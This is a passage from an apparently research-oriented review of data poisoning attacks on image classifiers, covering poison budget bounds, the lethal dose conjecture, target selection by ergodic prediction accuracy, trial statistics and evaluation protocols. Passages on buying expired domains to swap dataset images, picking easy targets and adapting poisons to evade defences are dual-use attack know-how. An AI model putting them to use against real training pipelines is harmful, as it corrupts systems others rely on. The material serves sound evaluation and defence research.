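The minimum comes from asking how the loss would change if all the last layer's weights grew in proportion. For an image with label *y*, let *h*ₖ be the logit of class *k* and *p*ₖ its probability. The loss changes at the rate

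> *q* = (*p*₁*h*₁ + … + *p*_K*h*_K) − *h*_y,

where *K* is the number of classes. If the network confidently misclassifies an image, *q* is positive, because larger weights would make the error worse. If it classifies the image correctly but with some doubt, *q* is usually negative, because larger weights would remove some of the doubt.

The derivation has four steps:

1. Multiply each entry of the gradient condition by the corresponding weight and add up the results. This gives *q*(*T*) + *s* × *q*(*P*) = 0, where *q*(*T*) and *q*(*P*) are averages over the clean images and the poisons. At bad weights *q*(*T*) is often positive, so *q*(*P*) must be negative enough to balance it.
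2. Find the most negative *q* that one poison can have. This occurs when every other class's logit is below the label's by the same amount, *d*. Then *q* = −*d*(*K* − 1)*e*^(−*d*) / (1 + (*K* − 1)*e*^(−*d*)).
3. Set the derivative with respect to *d* to zero, which gives (*K* − 1)*e*^(−*d*) = *d* − 1. Substituting this into the formula for *q* leaves simply *q* = −(*d* − 1).
4. Write *u* for *d* − 1. The equation becomes *u* × *e*^*u* = (*K* − 1)/*e*. Lambert's W function is defined as the solution of such equations, so *u* = W((*K* − 1)/*e*).

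No poison can contribute more than this, so the attacker needs

> *s* ≥ *q*(*T*) / W((*K* − 1)/*e*).

If *q*(*T*) is zero or negative, the formula sets no minimum. The last column below shows the smallest possible budget when *q*(*T*) is 0.3.

| Classes | W((*K* − 1)/*e*) | Minimum poisons, relative to the clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 108% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 27% |
| 100 | 2.63 | 11% |
| 200 | 3.15 | 9.5% |
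| 1,000 | 4.42 | 6.8% |

The minimum falls because a network can assign a lower probability to a poison's label when more wrong classes share the rest. The most effective poison is one whose label already has a probability of 78% with two classes, or 18% with 1,000. At the lower probability, growing the weights would reduce the loss much faster, so each poison has a larger effect.

The formula doesn't prove that adding classes makes attacks easier, because a lower minimum only means that the theorem rules out fewer attacks. With two classes and a linear classifier, meeting the minimum is also enough to reach the weights, provided the poisons can take any values. With more classes, the full condition requires every number in a *K* × *K* table to cancel, but the derivation uses only the sum of the table's diagonal. For ten classes, that is one equation in place of 100, and for 1,000 classes,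 one in place of a million. An attacker could satisfy that equation and still be unable to satisfy the full condition.

The numerator can also change, because *q*(*T*) depends on the dataset and on which bad weights the attacker chooses. For deep networks, the minimum covers only the last layer, but the poisons must also cancel the gradients of all earlier layers.

The experiments give little support to the lower minimums proven with the correct number of classes, which are about 33% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for TinyImageNet. Lu and colleagues found the two-class denominator a much better indicator of when the attack reaches its goal, even on datasets with more classes, and they use it for their published thresholds of 129% and 108%, respectively.

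An attacker can also do harm with less poison than the minimum, without reaching the chosen weights. With 3% poisons, well below either minimum, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by more than 13 points on both datasets. The minimum applies only to reaching the chosen weights, and it doesn't cover backdoors or attacks on single images.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A second theoretical argument concerns how much poisoning any training method could withstand when predicting the class of one test image. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures that no method can withstand more than *N*/*n* poisons, up to an unspecified constant factor. Here *N* is the number of training images, and *n* is the smallest number of clean training images that the best possible method would need to classify the test image reliably.

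The idea is that if *n* images are enough to learn a task, poisoning one image in every *n* puts, on average, one poisoned image into each sample of that size. A task that takes many examples to learn is therefore easier to poison. The attacker in the conjecture can add any images, remove others and choose the labels freely.

Wang and colleagues prove the relationship in three simplified settings. In the easiest, a perfect feature extractor has already sorted the images into *K* equal groups, and the victim only has to learn which label belongs to each group. To label a test image, it needs an example from that image's group. On average, one in *K* random examples comes from that group, so *n* grows in proportion to *K*. An attacker can defeat any method by poisoning a share of the dataset proportional to 1/*K*, for example by swapping the labels of two whole classes. The result looks exactly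 like an honest dataset in which the two names had the opposite meanings, so no method could detect the swap.

As classes are added, that share shrinks in proportion to the average class, which makes up 1/*K* of the dataset. In this setting, the lethal dose is therefore always the same fraction of an average class. If the dataset stays the same size while the number of classes rises, the attacker needs fewer poisons, but only because each class has fewer images. If each class keeps its size, the number of poisons doesn't change.

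In the hardest setting, images have nothing in common, so the victim can only memorise each one's label. The lethal share is then proportional to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of distinct images, and does not depend on the number of classes. The third setting represents each class as a cloud of points around a centre. There the lethal share falls as the number of classes grows. It is also smaller for a test image that lies almost as close to a second centre as to its own, so it can differ greatly between two images in the same dataset.

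The conjecture implies that more clean data should help a defender who uses it well. Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence by Levine and Feizi, splits the training set into many parts, trains a separate network on each and lets the networks vote. If 900 of 1,200 networks vote *cat* and 300 vote *dog*, an attacker needs to add at least 300 poisons to change the result, because each poison enters only one part and can change only one vote. With twice as much data, the defender could train twice as many networks of the same quality, and the attacker would need twice as many poisons. Extra classes weaken the defence, because each network then needs more images to learn them all.

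Making better use of the images has a similar benefit. When Wang and colleagues used stronger data augmentation, each network needed fewer images, so they could divide the data into more parts. The defence could then provably withstand roughly twice as many poisons on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB, at similar accuracy.

All of this is consistent with Carlini and Terzis, whose 300 poisons kept working as the dataset grew. They tested ordinary training, while the conjecture concerns the best possible training method, so an undefended network may fail with far fewer poisons than the lethal dose.

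The conjecture also concerns one test image at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that applying it to overall accuracy overestimates what an attacker can do, because poisons that change one prediction may not change another, so one small set may not cause errors on many images.

### How many images could an attacker control?

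An experimenter can easily poison 10% or 50% of a class, but an outside attacker would have to get that many pictures into the victim's collection. To see how many one source might supply, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the name of each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source provided between 5 images (for *frog*) and 14 (for *dog*), averaging about 8. The five largest sources together provided between 20 and 36.

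The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 10% of a class is therefore close to what the largest single source could supply. The TinyImageNet budget of 50% is more than the five largest sources supplied for any of the ten words. For ImageNet, 10% of one class is about 130 images, or 0.01% of the dataset. Geiping and colleagues used five times that share in their main ImageNet test.

The count is a rough guide, since it covers one search engine and ten everyday words. A rare plant or an obscure machine may have far fewer sources, each with a larger share of the class. Sources also don't correspond one-to-one with attackers, because a photo-sharing site hosts pictures from many people and one person can post on many sites.

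Some very large datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the images. If the owner of an old site lets its domain expire, someone else can buy the domain and put different images at the listed addresses. Carlini and other researchers have described this weakness. An attacker can use it only on domains that are for sale, so the number of images they can replace in any one class depends partly on luck.

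The limit on a single class matters most for attacks whose poisons must all carry the adversarial label. MetaPoison worked with poisons from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and universal backdoors spread theirs over every label. These attacks can draw on the whole dataset but may need more poisons. For all of these attacks, poisoning percentages taken from small datasets become unrealistic at web scale. Carlini and Terzis calculate that, at the rates earlier attacks on ordinary classifiers required, an attacker would have to alter a million of the images used to train CLIP.

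Larger datasets don't necessarily make poisons more expensive to compute, since the cost of gradient matching depends mainly on the number of poisons.

### Isolating the number of classes

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) tests attacks on the overall accuracy of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The classifiers start from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, and both datasets have 50,000 training images of the same size. The attacks were generally weaker on CIFAR-100, which has more classes.

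However, CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, shows different objects, and had a lower clean accuracy (79.90% instead of 93.03%). The results on CIFAR-100 also depended heavily on what the attacker could do to the poisons. With 1,500 poisons, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by 36.78 points when the researchers put no constraints on the poisoned images, but by only 3.29 points when they did. Theoretical minimums that allow any kind of poison may therefore be a poor guide to what a constrained attacker would need.

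Schneider and colleagues tested universal backdoors on 2,000 to 6,000 classes. They avoided some of these differences by drawing all the images from one collection, but the number of poisoned images per label changed along with the number of classes.

In a test of class count alone, every training set would come from the same collection, such as ImageNet, and the image size, architecture and perturbation bound would stay the same. Adding classes must change either the total number of images or the number per class, so the test needs two series, one with the total fixed and one with the number per class fixed. In this example, the attacker always has 50 poisons, all from the class with the adversarial label.

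| Series | Classes | Images per class | Training images | Dataset share | Class share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed class size | 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Fixed class size | 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Fixed class size | 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| Fixed total | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Fixed total | 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Fixed total | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50% |

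If the class share determines success, the rate should stay level in the series with fixed class size and rise in the series with fixed total. If the dataset share determines it, the rate should fall in the series with fixed class size and stay level in the series with fixed total. If the rate stays level in both, that would suggest that only the number of poisons matters. Any other pattern would suggest that the classes themselves have an effect, or that several causes are combined.

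The smallest set of classes should be part of all the larger ones, so that every victim model can be tested with the same attacked images, adversarial labels and base images. Otherwise the larger sets could contain pairs of classes that are easier to attack. The experimenter also has to choose between training for a fixed number of epochs, which takes 100 times as many steps on 500,000 images as on 5,000, and training for a fixed number of steps, which uses each poison less often when the dataset is larger. Running the experiment both ways would show whether this choice affects the result.

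Clean accuracy is harder to control, because classifiers with more classes usually make more errors. The experimenter can limit the attack to images that the clean networks in every set classify correctly and with similar confidence. This removes much of the difference, but the features the networks learn still depend on the classes they were trained to separate.

CIFAR-100 allows an easier check. Its 100 classes form 20 broader groups of five, such as *fish* and *flowers*, so an experimenter can train on the same pictures with either 20 labels or 100. The poisons and their share of the dataset stay the same, but with 100 labels they make up five times as large a share of their class. The experimenter would therefore need another 100-label run with a fifth as many poisons to see whether class size accounts for any difference.

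## Which images should be attacked, and how many trials are enough?

An attack's success rate is an average over the images, labels and networks tested. A different set of ten images may give a very different average, even with the same architecture, poison count and perturbation bound.

### Fixed class pairs

Early papers mostly used one or two pairs of classes and ran few trials. Zhu and colleagues targeted 50 frog images, but made the poisons for all of them from the same five ship images. Shafahi and colleagues ran 30 trials per setting on two pairs. Saha and colleagues drew pairs at random, but reported only ten trials on CIFAR-10.

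In their 2021 benchmark paper, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran two of these attacks on the original pairs and compared the results with those for randomly drawn pairs, using 100 trials each.

| Attack | Original pair | Success on the original pair | Success on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Airplane, to be labelled *frog* | 80% | 92% |
| Convex polytope | Frog, to be labelled *ship* | 83% | 88% |

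Both attacks did worse on the original class pairs, so the early papers had not picked unusually easy ones. These figures are not enough to support Schwarzschild and colleagues' conclusion that success rates are "highly class pair dependent". Each difference has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the 12-point gap is probably real but the 5-point gap could easily be chance. With only one pair per attack, it is also hard to tell how much success rates vary between pairs.

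Huang and colleagues judged the airplane and frog pair to be representative for MetaPoison, but the same pair was harder than average for feature collision. A pair that is typical for one attack may therefore be a poor choice for testing another.

### 900 goals in one class

Attack success can vary even more between images of the same class than between pairs of classes. Xu and colleagues report a 78.94% success rate for gradient matching on airplanes, averaged over 900 goals with eight victim models each. A goal combines one image with one adversarial label.

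The average describes few of these goals well. For 528 of them (58.67%), all eight victims predicted the adversarial label. For 157 (17.44%), at most three victims did, a success rate below 40%. The remaining 215 goals had four to seven successes.

Eight successes in eight trials don't prove that an attack always works, because an attack with a true success rate of 69% would succeed in all eight about 5% of the time.

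### Predicting which images are hard to attack

Xu and colleagues looked for a way to tell hard images from easy ones without running any attacks. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of correct predictions that clean networks make for an image over the whole course of training:

> EPA = (number of correct predictions) / (*M* × *N*),

where *M* is the number of clean networks, each starting from different random weights, and *N* is the number of epochs. On CIFAR-10 they trained 100 networks for 40 epochs and recorded each network's prediction after every epoch, which gives 4,000 predictions per image. The same 100 networks serve for the whole test set. For transfer learning, they use the network's confidence in the true class instead of counting right and wrong answers.

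Three car images show the range. Each success rate covers nine adversarial labels and eight victims per label.

| Image | EPA | Correct predictions out of 4,000 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 0.9988 | about 3,995 | 22.22% |
| Second car | 0.6775 | 2,710 | 90.28% |
| Third car | 0.0275 | 110 | 98.61% |

To test the measure, Xu and colleagues took the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each CIFAR-10 class. They attacked all 1,000 images with every possible adversarial label and trained eight victim models for each combination, for 72,000 runs. Among airplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on high-EPA images and 93.83% of the time on low-EPA images. The gap was much smaller for cats and dogs. Clean networks classify only 83% of cats and 86% of dogs correctly, compared with over 90% for every other class, and Xu and colleagues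 suggest that images in these two classes are easy to poison regardless of their EPA.

EPA also predicted attack success in transfer learning. Xu and colleagues tested only images that all the clean networks classified correctly at the end of training. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of high-EPA images and 28.4% of low-EPA images. Bullseye polytope succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7%, respectively.

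A simpler approach is to look at how confident one fully trained network is, as Shafahi and colleagues did when they attacked the airplanes their clean network was least sure of. Their success rate was 17 points higher than with random airplanes, but the standard error of that difference is 11 points, with 50 trials in one group and apparently 30 in the other, so the result is weak evidence on its own. Xu and colleagues compared two sets of airplanes that clean networks classified with over 99% confidence on average. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the set with an average EPA of 0.9955 and 91% of the time on the set with an average of 0.9249. Final confidence therefore misses some of the differences between images. Low confidence may still be a useful warning, but this comparison couldn't test that because Xu and colleagues left low-confidence images out of the second set.

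Extra poisons make up for only part of the difference. On the ten CIFAR-10 images with the highest EPA, increasing the number of poisons from 500 to 2,500 raised the success rate from 64% to 73%. On the ten with the lowest EPA, 50 poisons gave a 70% success rate. The choice of images can thus matter about as much as a fiftyfold difference in the number of poisons.

EPA has not been shown to work well beyond CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues first reported that it also predicted attack success on TinyImageNet, based on four high-EPA and four low-EPA images from a single class. With one adversarial label, gradient matching succeeded 19% of the time on the high-EPA images and 81% on the low-EPA images. The published average and spread for the high-EPA images imply that all the successes came from one image, on which the attack worked in six of eight runs. In their revised paper, they acknowledge that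 EPA is significantly less predictive on TinyImageNet. They suspect that having more classes and less distinct features makes clean networks' predictions less stable during training, but they did not test this.

### The effect of the adversarial label

EPA gives each image one score, so it can't predict which wrong label will be easiest to produce. Xu and colleagues averaged the success rates over the same 100 images per class, separately for each adversarial label. The table gives the averages for the hardest and easiest labels.

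| True class | Hardest label | Easiest label |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 57% | 74% |
| Car | 83% | 90% |
| Bird | 60% | 84% |
| Cat | 92% | 99% |
| Deer | 86% | 99% |
| Dog | 91% | 98% |
| Frog | 83% | 98% |
| Horse | 69% | 87% |
| Ship | 67% | 93% |
| Truck | 80% | 95% |

An experimenter who tested ships with only one adversarial label could have reported anything from 67% to 93%, depending on the label. Chance somewhat exaggerates the gaps, because the highest and lowest of nine averages would differ a little even if all the labels were equally hard. That could explain part of the 7-point gaps, but not the 26-point gap for ships.

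To predict the effect of the label, Xu and colleagues measure how far a clean network's weights must move before it gives the wrong answer. They compute the gradient *g* of the loss for the attacked image with the adversarial label. The *poisoning distance* δ is the smallest number for which a network with the weights

> *w* − δ × *g*

predicts that label. A program finds it by bisection, trying a step, then halving the range in which the answer must lie. All nine distances for one image and one network take 1.3 seconds to compute. They also use a lower bound on the number of poisons, similar to the one that Lu and colleagues derived for attacks on overall accuracy.

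In eight of the ten classes, the hardest label had a larger average distance than the easiest. The measure failed for cats, where the two were almost equal, and for horses, where the order was reversed. The distances also vary widely between images, with a typical standard deviation of 0.04 and averages around 0.1, so δ is a better guide to averages than to a single attack.

### Successes that need no poison

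Clean networks classified the third car correctly in only 110 of 4,000 predictions, so an attacker who just wanted it misclassified would usually have succeeded without poisoning anything. If the clean networks usually classified it as a truck, the same would be true of an attack with the label *truck*. A result is a *false success* when the victim outputs the adversarial label but would have done so without the poisons.

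Xu and colleagues checked for this in their comparison of adversarial labels. They left out 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and label (12.6%) because at least one clean network already predicted the adversarial label at the end of training. The 72,000 runs include these combinations, so false successes may have raised the rates for low-EPA images.

False successes cannot explain the gap between easy and hard airplanes, however. A clean network gives an image one label, which can match at most one of the nine adversarial labels, so false successes can add no more than 11.1 points to the average over all nine. Subtracting that maximum from the 93.83% for easy airplanes still leaves almost 83%, far above the 47.28% for hard ones. But in an experiment with a single adversarial label, the false-success rate for a given image could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

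Attacking only images that one clean network classifies correctly reduces the number of errors wrongly attributed to the poisons, but doesn't eliminate them. If clean networks get an image right 70% of the time, it has a 70% chance of passing this check, and some victims would misclassify it even without the poisons. Training several clean networks gives a better estimate of how often that happens. Suppose 6 of 20 clean networks give an image the adversarial label (30%), and 6 of 8 poisoned victims do (75%). The poisons then account for about 45 of the 75 percentage points.

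Xu and colleagues excluded every combination that any clean network got wrong in the attacker's favour. This is simpler than subtracting the clean rate, but stricter. It removes even a label that appears once in 100 clean runs, which contributes hardly anything to the success rate. The removed goals are probably among the easiest, and subtracting the clean rate would keep them.

### The hardest images or random ones?

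Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by the images that are hardest to poison, because an average over random images can hide frequent failures. Their results support this well. Gradient matching succeeds 79% of the time on airplanes, but it fails more than half the time on the 50 most consistently classified ones. Hard images can also show which of two attacks is stronger when both succeed on nearly all random images.

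Whether hard images matter to an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a smart attacker would choose an image that is easy to manipulate. Good candidates are images near the boundary between classes and images unlike the rest of their class. The classifier can change its decision on an unusual image without affecting many others. An attacker who needs to get any one of a hundred pictures past a filter can pick the easiest, so the average success rate understates the danger. But someone who wants a face-recognition system to misidentify them must use their own face, even if the system recognises it consistently.

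Images that are easy to attack are the worst case for a defender. If a defence is tested on images that are hard to attack, the attacks might have failed anyway. Xu and colleagues recommend that defenders compute EPA for important images and watch those with low scores. EPA requires the true label, which a defender may not have for new images, so they also propose measuring how often clean networks agree on the most common predicted label for an image. That label was correct for 80% of images in the CIFAR-10 test set, and for 99.6% of the fifth with the most consistent predictions.

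Unlike a set of hard images, a random sample estimates the success rate over all images and labels in the dataset, and it needs no theory of what makes an image hard. The 50 hardest airplanes are only 5% of the airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set, and the measure used to choose them is sometimes wrong, depends on the networks used to compute it, and does poorly on TinyImageNet. For datasets with many classes, the main result should therefore come from a random sample, with hard and easy images reported separately where the measure has been shown to work. Publishing the result for each image would let readers calculate both the average and the spread, which can't be recovered from the average alone.

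### Error bars

If the trials are independent, the standard error of a success rate *p* measured in *n* trials is

> √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

In 95% of experiments, the measured success rate is within about two standard errors of the true rate, if successes and failures are both reasonably common.

| Measured success rate | 10 trials | 25 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.8 points | 10.0 points | 5.0 points |
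| 80% | 12.6 points | 8.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 90% | 9.5 points | 6.0 points | 3.0 points |

A 50% success rate in ten trials is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 80%. For the 60% that Shafahi and colleagues measured in 30 trials, the range is about 42% to 78%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials.

The formula doesn't work when an attack never succeeds, because it gives an error of zero. Schwarzschild and colleagues replace *p* with 50% when there are fewer than five successes or failures, so they report 0% ± 10 points for the three attacks that failed in all 25 from-scratch trials on TinyImageNet. This is suitably cautious, but half of that range is below zero, which is impossible for a success rate.

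When an attack fails in all 25 trials, an upper limit on its success rate is more informative than the observed rate of 0%. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of 25 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁵. This falls to 5% when *p* is 11.3%, so the experiment rules out rates above 11.3% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 5% or 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the limit, giving 12% here. The exact limit is 26% after zero successes in ten trials and 3% after zero in 100.

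### Repeated training on one image

These formulas assume that trials are independent, which isn't true when victim models are trained on the same poisons. If one of the ten birds that Huang and colleagues attacked is an easy target, all six models trained on its poisons are likely to misclassify it.

Suppose an experimenter attacks ten images and trains eight victims for each. The attack succeeds every time on eight of the images and never on the other two, so the success rate is 80%. Treating the 80 runs as independent gives a standard error of 4.5 points, but the experiment sampled only ten images. The standard deviation of their ten success rates is 42 points, and dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 13.3 points, three times as large. The second calculation is correct whenever each image has the same number of victims and the aim is to estimate the success rate for other images.

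Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two victims trained on the same poisons agree no more often than victims from different cases, and 1 if they always agree. With *m* images and *k* victims for each, the experiment is worth

> *m* × *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

independent trials. The shares that Xu and colleagues report for their 900 goals imply a ρ between about 0.3 and 0.8. The table uses 0.5.

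| Images | Victims per image | Training runs | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 2 | 80 | 53 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 32 |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 18 |

A fixed number of training runs is best used to attack as many different images as possible. Repeating some images is still useful because making new poisons can take more compute than training another victim, as with MetaPoison. Repeated training is also the only way to tell whether the attack on an image fails every time or failed once by chance.

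Trials can share pretrained networks as well as the attacked image. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the feature collision and convex polytope papers ran every trial in an experiment on the same pretrained networks, so an oddity of one network could affect all the results. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead pick one of ten pretrained networks at random for each trial.

### Telling two attacks apart

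Comparing attacks takes more trials than measuring one, because both rates are uncertain. A common standard is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of independent trials needed for each attack is then about

> 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true success rates.

| True success rates | Trials needed per attack |
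|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 17 |
| 32% and 44% | 253 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 80% and 90% | 197 |
| 80% and 85% | 903 |

The second row uses the rates that gradient matching and bullseye polytope achieved against TinyImageNet models trained from scratch. The benchmark ran 25 trials of each attack, about a tenth of the number needed to rank them reliably. A small experiment is enough to distinguish an attack that usually works from one that rarely does, but showing that an attack beats the best earlier one by 5 points takes hundreds of trials.

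Running both attacks on the same cases, as Schwarzschild and colleagues do, can reduce the number of cases needed. The experimenter can then ignore the cases where both attacks succeed or both fail, and count how often each attack was the only one to succeed. If the two TinyImageNet attacks gave different results in only 20% of cases, about 107 shared cases would be enough instead of 253 per attack. This comparison requires the result of each case, so two published averages aren't enough.

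### Sampling from 999,000 pairs

Estimating the average success rate takes no more trials on a dataset with 1,000 classes than on CIFAR-10, even though there are 999,000 ordered class pairs instead of 90. The standard error depends on the number of trials, and with 100 randomly drawn cases it is at most 5 percentage points on either dataset. A hundred trials on one fixed pair estimate the success rate for that pair only.

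The simplest method is to draw a test image at random for each trial, then draw the adversarial label at random from the other classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images in each of its 1,000 classes, so every pair of true class and adversarial label is equally likely. When classes differ in size, this method picks large classes more often. Drawing the class first and then an image from it gives each class the same weight.

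Randomly drawn pairs of classes are rarely similar. If each class has nine close relatives, as the average organism does in Peychev and colleagues' groups, only 0.9% of pairs are similar. A sample of 100 pairs would contain about one similar pair on average, and would have a 40% chance of containing none. To test attacks that make a classifier mistake one dog breed for another, an experimenter has to sample similar pairs deliberately.

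Researchers could run 50 trials on random similar pairs and 50 on random dissimilar ones, and report the two success rates separately. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by each group's share of all pairs. Similar pairs make up 0.9% of all pairs, so if the attack succeeded on 80% of the similar pairs and 40% of the dissimilar ones, the overall rate would be 0.009 × 80% + 0.991 × 40%, or 40.4%. The plain average of the 100 trials, 60%, would be far too high. Each group's rate would have a standard error of 6 to 7 percentage points, since it comes from only 50 trials.

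## What should a complete evaluation protocol specify?

Sampling and trial numbers are only two of the decisions that shape a poisoning experiment. Researchers in other areas of security also leave important decisions unstated or make them badly. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in each. The pitfalls include unrepresentative data, settings tuned on the test set, missing baselines and unsuitable measures of success, all of which can also occur in poisoning experiments.

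### Ten decisions, in order

1. **Goal and success.** State whether the attacker wants one particular wrong label, any wrong label or lower overall accuracy, and which test images count. The same victim can have a much higher success rate under one definition than under another.
2. **The attacker's knowledge.** List what the attacker knows about the victim's architecture, weights, training data and defences, and whether they can change labels. A term such as "grey-box" is not enough, because papers define it differently.
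3. **Data.** Give the number of classes, the number of training images in each class, the image size, and the method of drawing the attacked images and adversarial labels. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a difference between two datasets comes from the number of classes.
4. **Budget.** Report the poison count, the dataset share and the class share, and say whether poisons replace images or add to them. Any one of these figures can mislead on its own.
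5. **Perturbation bound.** State ε and any change that it doesn't limit, such as a colour shift or a visible trigger. Save the poisons as ordinary image files before training, because rounding can erase very small changes.
6. **Victim training.** Give the architecture, starting weights, optimiser, number of epochs, batch size and augmentation. Ordinary flips and crops can be enough to make an attack fail.
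7. **Controls.** Train comparison networks that leave out parts of the attack. Otherwise the success rate may include errors that the poisons didn't cause.
8. **Defences.** Test the attack with and without a defence, and let the attacker adapt to that defence. A victim may use one, and an attacker may know about it.
9. **Computing cost.** Report the hardware and the hours spent on making poisons, training victims and running defences. A method that works on ten classes may be unaffordable on 1,000.
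10. **Release.** Publish the code, random seeds, poisons and result of every trial. Other researchers can then run a new attack on the same cases and compare the results case by case.

The experimenter should also choose the attack's settings using cases that don't count towards the final result. Suppose 20 versions of an attack each have a true success rate of 50%, and the experimenter tests each in 25 independent trials. By chance alone, the best version would score about 69% on average. Arp and colleagues call this pitfall biased parameter selection and recommend a separate validation set to avoid it.

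### Controls

The most important control is a set of clean networks, trained in the same way as the victims but without the poisons. For an attack on a single image, the experimenter counts how often these networks already predict the adversarial label for that image. For a backdoor, the experimenter runs them on triggered test images, because some patterns can cause even a clean network to misclassify images. Lin and colleagues' success rates for faint noise patterns are hard to interpret without this check.

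Another control uses the unaltered base images in place of the poisons. If the poisons replaced their base images in the dataset, restoring the originals gives the clean dataset, so the clean networks already serve as this control. If the attacker added the poisons instead, the experimenter should train networks with the same number of unaltered copies added. Adding 250 pictures of dogs to a class of 500 may make a network more likely to predict *dog*, even if nobody has altered them. For a backdoor that changes labels, the control keeps the false labels but leaves out the trigger.

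The experimenter should also replace the attacker's changes with random noise within the same ε, to test whether the attack needs carefully chosen changes or whether any disturbance would work. Optimised changes often push many pixel values to the limit, while noise drawn evenly between −8 and 8 has a root-mean-square size of only 4.6. Adding or subtracting exactly 8 at random gives a stronger comparison, although pixels close to black or white can't always change by the full amount.

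In a hypothetical test that combines these controls, an attacker adds 50 altered dog images to the training data so that the victim model will label a particular cat *dog*.

| Training data | Networks that label the cat *dog* |
|---|---|
| Clean dataset | 4% |
| With 50 unaltered dog images added | 7% |
| With 50 dog images and random noise | 8% |
| With 50 poisons | 60% |

The extra dog images account for 3 percentage points, the noise for 1 and the optimised changes for 52. With 100 networks per row, differences of 1 or 3 points could easily be due to chance, but the 52-point difference could not.

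Finally, the experimenter should compare clean accuracy before and after poisoning, both overall and for the affected classes, which are the true class, the class with the adversarial label and any other class that supplies base images. A drop from 80% to 30% on one class lowers overall accuracy by 5 points with ten equally sized classes, but by only 0.05 points with 1,000. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so one network's accuracy on a single class has a standard error of almost 6 points when that accuracy is 80%. Averaging over many victim networks and cases gives a more reliable figure.

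### Why a defence must face an adapted attack

A success rate measured without a defence applies only to a victim who trains on the collected images without checking or cleaning them. Hong and colleagues found that a defence can reverse the ranking of attacks, so this rate doesn't show which attack is more dangerous to a victim who does check or clean the images.

A defence should be tested against attacks designed to evade it as well as existing attacks, because an attacker who knows the defence can design poisons to get past it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) demonstrated this for defences that remove unusual training examples. Many earlier attacks failed against these defences, but attacks designed to evade them raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier of film reviews from 12% to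 29%, with only 3% poisoned data. A defender who had tested only the earlier attacks would have greatly overestimated the protection. Both tasks involve text and two classes, so the figures don't carry over to image datasets with many classes.

Gradient matching usually failed against random image flips and crops until the attacker included them in the optimisation. The same approach can work against other defences. If the victim denoises every image, the attacker can pass the poisons through that step while optimising them. If the victim discards images with unusual features, the attacker can add a penalty for such features to the objective.

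A defence may be insecure even if an attack adapted to it fails. The people who invented the defence often design that attack too, and they have little incentive to make it strong. They should therefore report what they tried, how long it took and whether the adapted attack works without the defence. If the attack fails even then, its failure against the defence is little evidence that the defence works.

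Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also concludes that many defences have not faced strong enough tests against adaptive attackers. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that if a standard benchmark's attacks never change, a defence can look robust because it suits the old ones. It proposes annual rounds with new attacks.

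The protocol should also test poison detectors on datasets with a realistic proportion of poisons. A detector that finds 95% of poisons and wrongly flags 1% of clean images would flag about 970 images on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, and 49% of them would be poisons. On ImageNet with 640 poisons, it would flag about 13,400 images, and fewer than 5% would be poisons. Ignoring how rare poisons are is called base-rate neglect, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) includes it in its summary of Arp and colleagues' ten pitfalls.

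### Large comparisons of defences

In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) tested 16 mitigation methods, which try to remove a backdoor from a trained network. They combined eight attacks, three datasets, four architectures and three poisoning ratios into 288 scenarios. In each scenario, the defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, and they repeated each setting ten times with different clean images. They ran 122,236 experiments in total.

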